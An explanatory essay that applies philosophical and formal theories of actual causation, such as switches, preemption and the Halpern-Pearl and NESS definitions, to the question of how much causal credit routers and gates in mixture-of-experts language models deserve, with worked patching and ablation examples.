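# Causal credit for routers and gates in neural networks

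## What do routers and gates do, and what would it mean to credit one with an effect?

Causal credit assignment in neural networks is the attempt to determine how much each part of a network contributed to a given output. Researchers mostly do this by deleting or replacing the output of one part, running the network again and measuring how much the answer changes. This works fairly well for parts that compute content, such as a block of neurons that supplies "Paris" to complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. It is harder to apply to parts that determine which other parts run, or how much weight another part's output gets.

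In a mixture-of-experts language model, most layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each piece of text. The router is a small function that scores the experts to determine which ones run. Routers are a kind of gate, a component whose output multiplies or selects the output of another component.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into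 a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer puts n parallel feed-forward blocks and a router where an ordinary transformer has a single feed-forward block. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the formula for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the company Mistral AI:

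y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = Softmax(TopK(x · W_g))

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is that expert's gate weight.

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W_g, which yields one score per expert.
2. TopK keeps the K highest scores and replaces all the others with minus infinity.
3. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The surviving scores become positive weights that sum to 1, and the rest become exactly 0.
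4. The selected experts process x. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by its gate weight and adds them up.

The design skips experts with a weight of 0 so that the model can hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. For example, if K is 2 and the eight scores are 2.0, 1.0 and six zeros, only the first two experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

Some models apply the softmax before selecting experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe a layer that runs the softmax over the scores of all the experts and then uses only the top K weights. With the same eight scores, the two selected experts get weights of about 0.46 and 0.17, which no longer sum to 1. If the score of an unselected expert rises a little, the weights of the selected experts fall, even though the unselected expert still computes nothing. In Mixtral's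 version, an unselected score has no effect until it overtakes a selected one.

The router is much smaller than the experts it selects. Based on the dimensions Jiang and colleagues list, W_g has 4,096 × 8 entries, or about 33,000 parameters, while each expert has about 176 million. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters across its 32 layers and uses 13 billion of them on each token. The router selects 2 of 8 experts at each layer, so there are 28 possible pairs per layer.

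Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, divides its capacity much more finely. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers with 128 experts each, 8 of which run per token, so each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters are active on each token.

Some designs add shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects. Whatever a shared expert contributes, then, the router's selection did not bring it in. The Qwen team used shared experts in earlier models (the mixture-of-experts model in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has 8 of them beside 64 routed ones) and dropped them in Qwen3. Engmann and colleagues experimented on the last three models in this table:

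| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (the first without routing) | 64 | 6 | 2 |

In all of these, each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this token choice and contrasts it with expert choice, where each expert takes a fixed quota of tokens.

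The word "expert" is misleading, at least for Mixtral, because its experts don't seem to specialise by subject. Jiang and colleagues counted which experts the router selected on different kinds of text and found nearly the same distribution for papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did find looked more like syntax. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code through the same expert, and it did the same with the indentation of code. Neighbouring tokens at layer 15 also shared a first-choice expert between 23.6 and 28.4 per cent of the time, depending on the text, compared with 12.5 per cent for random assignment.

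Counts like these show which expert ran but not what would have happened without it, and Engmann and colleagues warn against inferring the second from the first. They took four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to remove, such as how often an expert runs, and compared them with the effects of removing experts at single tokens. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage.

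### Selecting and weighting

The router selects experts and weights them. Selection is discrete because an expert is either in the set or out of it, while the weights vary continuously with the scores.

Mixtral's formula with K = 2 illustrates the difference. If the three leading scores are 2.0, 1.01 and 1.00, the top two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering the top score to 1.9 shifts those weights to about 0.71 and 0.29 but keeps the same two experts. Lowering the second score by 0.02 instead replaces the second expert with the third, which immediately gets a weight of about 0.27. This change is five times smaller than the first, yet more than a quarter of the layer's mixture now comes from a different sub-network.

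In the limiting cases, the router performs only one of the two operations. With K = 1 in Mixtral's formula, the softmax of the single score is always 1, so the router only selects. With K = n, every expert runs, so the router only weights. Real models lie in between, so an experiment that changes "the router" usually changes both selection and weighting, and its result may not be due to the selection.

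There is some evidence that scaling is useful even when a gate has nothing to select among. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined Switch Heads, an attention design in which a gate picks among several experts. They cut the number of experts to one, so that the gate could only scale the signal, and substantial performance gains remained. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole gain to routing. This result concerns a trained model's benchmark performance and does not show what a gate did in a particular run.

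### Other gates

Multiplying one signal by another is a much older device than the mixture-of-experts language model. Qiu and colleagues write the general form as

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

where Y is the signal, X is the input from which the model computes the gate, σ is a function such as the sigmoid (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The LSTM, a recurrent network of 1997 that reads a sequence step by step, has gates of this kind on writing to its memory, on keeping what is there and on reading it out. Gated feed-forward units use the same device inside a single block. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the inner formula of an expert in the models that it examines as W_down(W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x)), with Act an activation function. Mixtral's experts are gated in this way too, so a routed expert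 contains gates of its own, 14,336 of them in Mixtral's case.

Attention has a similar division of labour. An attention head computes a value vector for each earlier token and adds these vectors up, each multiplied by an attention weight. The attention pattern determines which tokens the head moves information from, and the value vectors carry that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of tokens is completely separable from what information is moved. A large attention weight therefore doesn't prove that a token contributes much, because the size of its contribution is its weight times the length of its value vector. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites this result from 2020.

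*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) notes that attention weights are normalised, so more for one position means less for another, whereas ordinary gates can all open or close together. Mixtral's gate weights are normalised too. *The Quarks of Attention* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2022) uses "gating" only for multiplication. Selecting experts fits that definition in the formula, where an unselected expert is multiplied by 0, but in the actual computation that expert produces no output to multiply.

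### Measuring an effect

Measuring an effect requires a numerical score for the model's answer. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with Virginia as the correct token and Milan as the wrong one, so the score is logit(Virginia) − logit(Milan).

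Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the logit difference suits a transformer's structure better than the probability of the right answer does. Components add their outputs into the residual stream, and each addition moves the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. But a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

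The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. If the routing and the other gate weights stay fixed, setting expert i's output to zero subtracts G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x) from the layer's output. Lu and colleagues define an expert's contribution this way. They do not substitute another expert or rescale the remaining weights.

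The router adds no vector of its own to the residual stream, so there is nothing to subtract. Setting its scores to zero does not remove it either, because all eight scores are then tied and the layer still runs two experts with weights of one half each. Intervening on the selection means replacing it with another, and the measured effect is always relative to that replacement.

Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as a sequence of runs.

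- In the clean run the model reads the original prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its internal values.
- In the corrupted run it reads an altered prompt, for example "The Colosseum is in".
- In the patched run it reads the altered prompt again, while the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the patched run, the component carried something that matters for the answer. The rescue is the part of the clean score that the patch restores. If the logit difference is 5.0 in the clean run, 1.0 in the corrupted run and 3.0 after the patch, the rescue is 2.0. Zhang and Nanda divide the rescue by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means complete recovery. Here they would get 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5. Lu and colleagues report the rescue without dividing it.

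The choice of corruption can change the results considerably. Instead of swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, one can keep the text and add random noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a peak of importance in the feed-forward blocks two to five times as high as swapping words did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping. Lu and colleagues used noise, which may have affected their numbers.

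Patching also runs in two directions. Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logical circuit that the two tests can disagree. In the circuit, component C gives the right answer if either A or B does. Corrupting only one of A and B changes nothing, because the other still works, so neither appears to matter. But restoring either one alone in a corrupted run brings the right answer back.

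Such redundancy exists in trained models. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, other heads that were previously idle compensate, though usually not fully. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the effect of the original component shrank but remained visible.

### Two experts with the same effect

For example, a layer might have two experts, A and B, and a router that picks one of them. Whichever expert runs adds 2.0 to the answer score, and the rest of the model contributes 1.0. On this prompt the router picks A, so the score is 3.0.

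| Intervention | Expert that contributes | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 3.0 |
| Force the router to pick B | B | 3.0 |
| Delete A's output and keep B off | neither | 1.0 |

Forcing the router to pick B changes nothing, but deleting A's output while B stays off removes the full 2.0. B computes nothing while the router picks A, so it cannot compensate for the deletion. In the circuit where A and B both work at once, deleting A has no visible effect.

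The example is simpler than any real model. Only one expert runs, so the router selects but does not weight. No later layer responds differently to A than to B. And two trained experts would be unlikely to add the same amount to the decimal. But real models can also have large redundancy. When Engmann and colleagues deleted seven of the eight active experts in a layer of OLMoE, the model's average prediction error rose by less than 0.083 nats, a small amount, at each layer they tested among the first ten. At the last layer, it rose by 0.431 nats.

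Both results in the table are correct, but they suggest different amounts of credit for the router. If a component gets credit only when changing it would have changed the score, the router gets 0, because its other choice leads to the same score. But A supplied the 2.0 in this run, and A ran only because the router picked it. If credit is traced back through the steps that actually produced the answer, the router seems to deserve some too.

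Expert A's credit of 2.0 also depends on keeping B off after A is deleted. Forcing the router to B removes A's contribution as completely as deleting A does, but the score stays at 3.0.

Most people would agree that the router's choice caused the answer to come by way of A. More measurements on this model cannot settle whether it also caused the answer itself, since every score in the example is already known. Philosophers call this sort of factor a switch, and they disagree about whether a switch is a cause of what happens at the end of the route it selects.

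## Does a switch cause a result that would have come about anyway?

The standard example of a switch comes from Hall's *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (2000). Beckers and Vennekens retell it in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* as follows. An engineer stands by a switch in the tracks as a train approaches. She flips the switch, and the train takes the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one. The two tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches its destination either way. If both tracks take equally long, did flipping the switch cause the train to arrive?

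Beckers and Vennekens think that intuitively it did not, and most people would probably agree. However, there is a simple argument that it did.

### The argument from the chain

One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Philosophers in the tradition that David Lewis began in 1973 hold that this dependence is enough for causation. Many people also assume that causation is transitive, meaning that if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. Together these ideas give the following argument.

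1. If the engineer had not flipped the switch, the train would not have been on the left-hand track. So the flip caused the train to be on the left-hand track.
2. If the train had not been on the left-hand track, it would not have arrived. So being on the left-hand track caused the arrival.
3. Causation is transitive, so the flip caused the arrival.

Step 2 holds even though the train could have taken the right-hand track. In this kind of reasoning, one imagines away a single event and leaves everything before it as it was. The switch still points left, so if the train is not on the left-hand track, it is not on the right-hand track either, and no train arrives.

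The two-expert example has the same structure as the train example. Only the deletion lowered the score, because deleting A's output while B stays off is like removing the train from the left-hand track, whereas forcing the router to pick B is like leaving the switch alone.

There are good reasons to think that causation is transitive. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, points out that we establish causal connections by tracing causal chains. Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, explains why this seems legitimate. Scientists typically explain how C causes E by describing the mechanisms in between and showing how each link connects to the next. If C could still fail to cause E, the explanation would be missing something, and it is hard to say what fact could complete it.

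Transitivity also helps to explain preemption, where one cause produces the result and so stops a backup from producing it. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if he loses his nerve. The trainee's shot clearly caused the death, even though the death does not depend on it. Lewis originally solved this problem by defining causation as a chain of dependence. The bullet's presence in mid-air depends on the trainee's shot. The death depends on the bullet, because the supervisor has already held her fire by then, and the victim would have survived if the bullet had vanished in flight.

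Transitivity solves only some cases of preemption, the problem that made it attractive to Lewis. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If her rock had vanished at any point on its way, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. As Hall points out in *Two Concepts of Causation*, the shattering therefore depends on no stage of her rock's flight, so there is no chain of dependence to trace.

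### Chains that prove too much

The same reasoning leads to absurd results elsewhere. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Without the boulder he would not have ducked, and without ducking he would not have survived. If causation is transitive, the boulder caused his survival. In another example, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite caused him to press with his left hand and the press caused the explosion, but it seems wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion.

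Hitchcock also argues that transitivity cannot be what guides our judgements. To find the chain in the assassin's case, one has to think of a bullet that the story never mentions and imagine it vanishing. The chain in the hiker's case is easier to find, because the story says that he ducks and it is easy to imagine him not ducking. If people judged by chains, they would be surer about crediting the boulder than the trainee, but they credit only the trainee.

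Hall notes that we say lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, though a complete list of causes would include it. Someone could argue that flipping the switch is also a cause that people don't bother to mention. But the comparison is not very good, because there would have been no fire without oxygen, whereas the train would still have arrived without the flip.

Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one, and both tracks lead to the station. The flip does not seem to cause the train's arrival, which suggests that a cause should make a difference. Beckers and Vennekens propose a principle of asymmetry, under which an event is a cause only if its absence would not have been a cause of the same effect. If a chain of events along the left-hand track made the flip a cause of the arrival, a matching chain along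 the right-hand track would have made leaving the switch alone a cause too. By this principle, then, the flip is not a cause. In their survey, Beckers and Vennekens list Sartorio (2005) among those who find the counterexamples to transitivity convincing.

Beckers and Vennekens accept transitivity in a limited form. They suggest that when E depends on D and D depends on C, C causes E if and only if E also depends on C. E does depend on C in most everyday chains, which would explain why transitivity seems so obvious. In the railway case, the arrival does not depend on the flip, so the inference that the flip caused the arrival fails.

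The trainee assassin is a problem for this condition. If the story includes the bullet, the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the trainee's shot, but the death does not depend on the shot. The condition then implies that the trainee did not cause the death. If the story leaves out the bullet, there is no chain for the condition to apply to, but it would be odd if the trainee's guilt depended on whether someone mentioned the bullet. Beckers and Vennekens accept that they need to deal with such cases before anyone can adopt the condition.

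In fact, the two stories then have the same structure:

| | Assassin | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Trainee shoots | Engineer flips the switch |
| How it led to the result | The bullet flies | The train goes left |
| What would have happened otherwise | Supervisor shoots | The train goes right |
| Result either way | Victim dies | The train arrives |

Nearly everyone wants to say the trainee caused the death, and most people want to say the flip did not cause the arrival. The pattern of dependence among these steps is the same in both cases, so it can't justify treating them differently.

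### Holding the alternative fixed

Hitchcock and Yablo both try to explain preemption without relying on transitivity. Hitchcock asks what would have happened if the trainee had not shot and the supervisor had still not shot. The victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot counts as a cause.

Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, generalises the idea. Two people, Hit and Miss, roll bowling balls at a pin, and Hit's heavier ball knocks Miss's out of the way. Without Hit's throw, Miss's ball would have knocked down the pin. But if we hold fixed that Miss's ball never got near the pin, the pin would have stayed up without Hit's throw. Yablo calls this de facto dependence, meaning dependence with certain facts about the circumstances held fixed.

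De facto dependence is not transitive, partly because the facts to hold fixed can change from one link in a chain to the next. Yablo considers a skier who breaks her wrist, has to type a paper instead of writing it by hand, and later publishes it. He finds no plausible set of facts that, held fixed, would make the publication depend on the accident.

The railway case is less straightforward than the skiing accident. The right-hand track actually stayed empty. If we hold that fixed and suppose the switch was not flipped, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. The flip therefore passes the same test as the trainee's shot.

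One could object that the right-hand track's being empty and the train's being on the left-hand track are a single fact about which track the train took, and that both tracks lead to the station. That is a reasonable way to describe a railway, but it's less natural for the two assassins, who are separate people with separate guns. Yablo asks that the facts held fixed be as natural as possible, but he admits that the approach is not fully worked out, and it doesn't yet settle the railway case.

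### Dependence and production

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence holds when the effect would not have happened without the cause. Production holds when the cause helps bring about the effect through a continuous series of intermediate steps. Suzy's rock produced the bottle's shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it.

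Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy flies a bomber towards a target. Hundreds of miles away, her escort Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's action, but no physical process connects the two.

Hall thinks transitivity is true of production and false of dependence. If dependence were transitive, the enemy pilot's alarm clock would be a cause of the bombing. The alarm woke him in time to fly, which led Billy to shoot him down, and if Billy hadn't shot him down, there would have been no bombing.

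A case from Maudlin supports the idea that we can recognise production (what brought a result about) without knowing about dependence (what would have happened otherwise). In an imaginary world, particles affect each other only at very short range. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come close to it. We know that the collision with Q set P moving. But we don't know what would have happened without Q, because nearby equipment may have been tracking Q and might have intervened.

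In the railway case, the arrival does not depend on the flip. It is harder to say whether the flip helped to produce it. The moved rails push the wheels to the left, and the train then runs along the left-hand track to the station, so an unbroken physical chain connects the flip to the arrival. But the engine supplies the motion, and the switch only directs it. Hall says he is much more confident of the distinction between dependence and production than of his analysis of production, so it would be unwise to expect a precise answer.

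Another argument for counting the flip as a cause uses what Hall calls intrinsicness, the thesis that whether a process is causal depends on what happens in it and on the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. Suppose workers had torn up the right-hand track the day before. The arrival would then have depended on the flip, so we would call the flip a cause. But everything that happened on the left-hand side would have been the same. It seems strange that the condition of a track the train never touched could decide whether the flip was a cause.

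This is probably the best argument for counting the switch as a cause, but Hall's work suggests a reply. He holds that intrinsicness is true of production but not of dependence. For example, what the enemy's distant commanders would have ordered determines whether the bombing depended on Billy. With the right-hand track torn up, the flip might be a cause only in the way that Billy's shot was, by keeping a danger away. Restoring the track removes both the danger and the dependence. The argument therefore works only if steering the train already counts as production.

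In a passage that Unwin quotes, Hall says that keeping transitivity means giving up any deep connection between dependence and the central kind of causation, and he calls this "a price well worth paying". Beckers and Vennekens report that he later rejected this position.

The same uncertainty affects routers. A gate weight that scales an expert's output seems to help produce the result. But in the two-expert example the router only selects, letting A run and keeping B from running. This is more like Billy's part in the bombing than Suzy's.

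Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, argues that not every sequence of consequences is a causal process, and that tracing one requires separating default states from departures from them. A railway switch might have a normal position, so that flipping it counts as a departure. A router has no obvious normal position, because it scores the experts afresh for every token.

### Describing the result more finely

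Another response is that the flip caused something, but "the arrival" describes it too vaguely. The train arrived by the left-hand track, and it would not have done so without the flip. If we mean the arrival by that track, the event depends on the flip, and we don't need to appeal to transitivity.

But describing the result as "arriving by the left-hand track" makes its dependence on the switch almost trivial, because the description already mentions the route. Lewis warns against specifying causes and effects too extrinsically. In his example, events a third of a century earlier caused him to speak a sentence, but they did not cause him to speak it "in the place where once I was a student". The description of the train's arrival likewise includes its history, although the train at the platform may be exactly as it would have been after the other route.

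It would be better to look for a difference in the train itself, such as mud on its wheels from the left-hand track. The event is then the arrival of a muddy train, which does depend on the flip. The question is how small a difference is enough to make the arrival a different event.

McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, explains the usual objection to very fine descriptions of events. Suppose a dog barks in the distance while Suzy breaks a window with a rock. The sound makes the glass vibrate imperceptibly, which slightly changes how it breaks. If any change in the manner of breaking makes it a different event, the dog's bark was a cause of the breaking, and so was nearly everything else in the neighbourhood. Lewis considered this objection decisive. He argued similarly that if the exact time of a death is essential to it, a doctor who keeps a patient alive from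 4:08 to 4:12 has caused the death that occurs at 4:12.

McDonnell finds the objection less convincing. The bark did affect the breaking, and philosophers like Lewis and Hall say they want to identify all the causes, whether or not anyone cares about them. He suggests that they have mixed up two concepts. Something makes a contribution if it affects the result in any way, and it makes a difference if it is responsible for a particular contrast that interests us, such as the window being broken rather than intact. If a firing squad of eight kills a prisoner, and each shot would have been fatal alone, every member made a contribution, but none individually made the difference between life and death. McDonnell does not say which concept is the right one to analyse.

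Describing the effect in fine detail also misses some causes. Hall describes Yablo's version of the rock-throwing case, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer and a propulsion system. If Suzy's throw had differed at all, the Smart Rock would have made the bottle shatter at exactly the same time and in the same way. Her throw is still a cause, but it makes no difference to even the smallest detail of the shattering, so the strategy leaves it out even though it counts the dog as a cause.

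L. A. Paul takes causes and effects to be aspects of events, whereas the standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, is that they are events. In the dog-bite case, as Unwin explains her view, the bite caused the pressing of the button to be left-handed, but the bomb went off because someone pressed the button, and the left-handedness was irrelevant. The aspect that the bite caused is not the aspect that caused the explosion, so transitivity does not imply that the bite caused the explosion.

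The railway seems to fit this pattern. The flip caused the journey to be a left-hand one, but the train arrived because the journey was to the station. This account is attractive because it preserves transitivity while denying that the flip caused the arrival. However, it assumes that if the train hadn't gone left, it would have gone right. If we remove the left-hand journey and put nothing in its place, the train doesn't arrive. So to decide whether an aspect is irrelevant, we still have to say what would replace it.

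Unwin objects that aspects would have to be extremely narrow to keep causal chains separate. Suppose two conversations are going on in the same room. What A says causes B to respond and what C says causes D to respond, but both chains pass through a single complex vibration of the air. One can split the vibration into A's part and C's part or in endless other ways, and Unwin argues that no way of splitting it is privileged.

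### What the router makes a difference to

Suppose the vector after the layer in the two-expert example has two numbers, and the first is the answer score. The rest of the model contributes (1, 0), expert A adds (2, 1) and expert B adds (2, −3). If the score is the logit difference between the correct token and a chosen wrong one, the correct token ranks higher whenever the score is positive.

| Result to be explained | Router picks A | Router forced to pick B | A deleted, B kept off |
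|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token ranks above the wrong one | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Vector after the layer | (3, 1) | (3, −3) | (1, 0) |

Neither the router's choice nor A's output made a difference to whether the correct token ranked higher, because a score of 1.0 would have been enough. A's output made a difference to the score of 3.0, but the router's choice did not. Both made a difference to the vector. So saying that the router "caused the answer" is not very informative without specifying which of these results is meant.

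Someone who thinks that routing is part of production, and that production is transitive, could still credit the router with helping to produce the score. But that would not mean the other expert would have produced a lower score.

Explaining the whole vector leaves nothing out, but almost every component would then count as a cause, because almost any component that runs will change the vector slightly. This is the same problem as in the barking dog example. A useful claim about the router would specify which part of the vector it changed, by how much, and what that part was for.

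The parts are easy to separate in the table because the score is the first number. Unwin's worry about the air in the room applies to a real model's vector, which can also be divided in many ways. The worry is less serious at the end of the network, where the score depends on only one direction in the vector and everything else can count as the remainder. This works less well in earlier layers, because later components may respond to the remainder and turn a difference there into a difference in the score, in which case the two routes were never equivalent.

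Even if the score stays the same, the second number may affect later text, because attention blocks at later positions can use what the model computed at this one. The −3 that B would have left could therefore change a later word. In that case, the router's choice might be a cause of the next sentence even though it made no difference to the present answer.

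## What do formal definitions of causation say about a router?

Whether the router in the two-expert example caused the score of 3.0 depends on what "cause" means, and several researchers have proposed definitions precise enough to calculate an answer. Most apply to structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that show how each variable's value depends on the others.

The two-expert example needs four variables, each of which is either 1 or 0:

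- S is 1 if the router picks A and 0 if it picks B.
- C1 is 1 if A adds its output to the layer.
- C2 is 1 if B adds its output.
- Y is 1 if the answer score is 3.0.

The equations are:

C1 = S; C2 = not S; Y = C1 or C2

On the prompt in the example, S = 1, so C1 = 1, C2 = 0 and Y = 1. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the same equations for an electric switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on a light. The equations also describe the railway with two tracks.

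An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Forcing the router to pick B means setting S to 0. C1 then becomes 0, C2 becomes 1, and Y stays at 1. Deleting A's output means setting C1 to 0. S is still 1, so C2 stays at 0 and Y falls to 0. These results match the scores of 3.0 and 1.0 in the example.

### Five definitions

The but-for test, which is common in law, counts something as a cause of a result if the result would not have occurred without it. Under this test, the router's choice did not cause the score, because Y is still 1 when S is 0.

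The but-for test misses causes that have a backup, such as the trainee assassin's shot. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore proposed a definition in 2001 that lets one hold other variables fixed while changing the supposed cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it by allowing those variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this definition, S = 1 caused Y = 1 if changing S would change Y while some set of other variables kept their actual values. In the example, C2 is actually 0. If C2 stays at 0 and S becomes 0, then C1 and Y are both 0, so the router's choice is a cause.

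Beckers and Vennekens proposed a definition that does not hold anything fixed. Beckers later showed in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) that it builds on an idea of the legal scholar Richard Wright. Wright held that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. This means that the cause belongs to a set of actual conditions that is enough to bring about the result but would not be enough without it. A condition can also be a NESS-cause through a chain of such steps.

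In the example, S = 1 is enough for C1 = 1, and C1 = 1 is enough for Y = 1, so S = 1 is a NESS-cause of the score. This test alone would count every such switch as a cause, because it allows chains. Beckers and Vennekens add the condition that the alternative must not also be a NESS-cause of the same result. S = 0 would have been enough for C2 = 1, which would have been enough for Y = 1, so the router's choice is not a cause by their definition.

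Beckers weakened this extra condition in a definition he calls CNESS, for "counterfactual NESS". The alternative may now lead to the same result, provided it does so by a different path. S = 1 leads to Y = 1 through C1. With S = 0, C1 is 0, which is not enough for Y = 1, and the result comes about through C2 instead. C2 is not on the original path, so the router's choice counts as a cause. Beckers argues that a cause can affect how a result comes about without affecting whether it does. This is a sensible reason to credit an assassin, but whenever a model gives each expert its own variable, picking another expert means taking another path.

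Lee and Bareinboim try to combine dependence with production. Under their definition, X = x caused Y = y if one can find another value of X, and if necessary new values for some other variables, that meet three conditions:

1. **Dependence:** Making all these changes together changes Y, and no smaller group of these variables could change it. The other variables may only be ones that would have kept their actual values if X alone had changed.
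2. **Production:** A path leads from X to Y, and each variable along it changes and is itself a cause of the result.
3. **Asymmetry:** If X had had the other value, that value would not have met the conditions of dependence and production for the same result.

In the router example, C1 and C2 both change when S changes, so the definition does not allow setting either of them separately. That leaves only the change from S = 1 to S = 0, which does not change Y. The condition of dependence fails, so the router's choice is not a cause.

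### Keeping B off

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the router's choice as a cause only because it allows C2 to stay at 0. In the network, this means deselecting A while preventing B from running, which leaves the layer in the same state as deleting A's output without replacing it. The score is 1.0 in both cases.

An ablation without replacement is a valid but-for test of A's output. It shows that, with B off, the score would have been 2.0 lower without that output. But it doesn't measure the effect of the router's choice, because the 2.0 is the difference between running A and running neither expert, and the router in the example can't choose to run neither. Treating the 2.0 as the effect of that choice relies on the same step that makes a switch look like a cause.

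A later paper by Beckers, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), starts from the idea that a cause is something the result would depend on if one ignored the backup. Lee and Bareinboim show that this approach also counts the switch as a cause. Removing the link from C2 to Y simplifies the model and is another way of leaving B out. Without that link, Y = 1 is no longer guaranteed when S = 0.

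Halpern recognises the problem with switches and shows that the answer depends on the choice of variables. He describes the railway in three ways, and each has an equivalent for the router:

| Variables in the railway model | Equivalent for the router | Is the switch a cause under the modified definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Which track the train took | Which expert ran | no |
| Whether each track was blocked | Whether each expert was disabled | no |
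| Whether the train went left, and whether it went right | Whether A ran, and whether B ran | yes |

A model with a single variable for the track cannot represent the train taking neither track. A model with variables for whether each track is blocked doesn't stop the train either, because both tracks are actually clear and those variables are held at their actual values. Only the model with separate variables for "went left" and "went right" lets us hold one of them at 0 and leave the train with nowhere to go.

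Halpern responds by appealing to normality. A world in which the switch points one way and the train does not go that way is less normal than the actual world, so we can disregard it. The same response seems reasonable for routers, because in ordinary operation a selected expert always runs. The state where the router picks B and B adds nothing exists only when an experimenter creates it. However, this response requires adding judgements of normality to the equations, and people may disagree about those judgements.

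### Suzy and Billy

Any definition that refuses to count a switch as a cause also has to deal with preemption, as when Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can reach it. Halpern and Lee and Bareinboim use these variables: ST and BT for whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH for whether their rocks hit the bottle, and BS for whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

SH = ST; BH = BT and not SH; BS = SH or BH

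Both children throw, so ST, BT, SH and BS are 1, and BH is 0. The five definitions give the following results for Suzy's throw.

- **But-for test:** If ST is 0, then SH is 0, BH is 1 and the bottle still shatters. Her throw is not a cause.
- **Modified Halpern-Pearl:** Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If BH stays at 0 and ST becomes 0, the bottle survives. Her throw is a cause.
- **Beckers and Vennekens:** If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit, so Billy's would have, and the bottle would have shattered. Her not throwing would therefore have been a NESS-cause of the same result, and her throw is not a cause.
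- **CNESS:** Her throw works through SH. Her not throwing would have worked through BH, which is a different path. Her throw is a cause.
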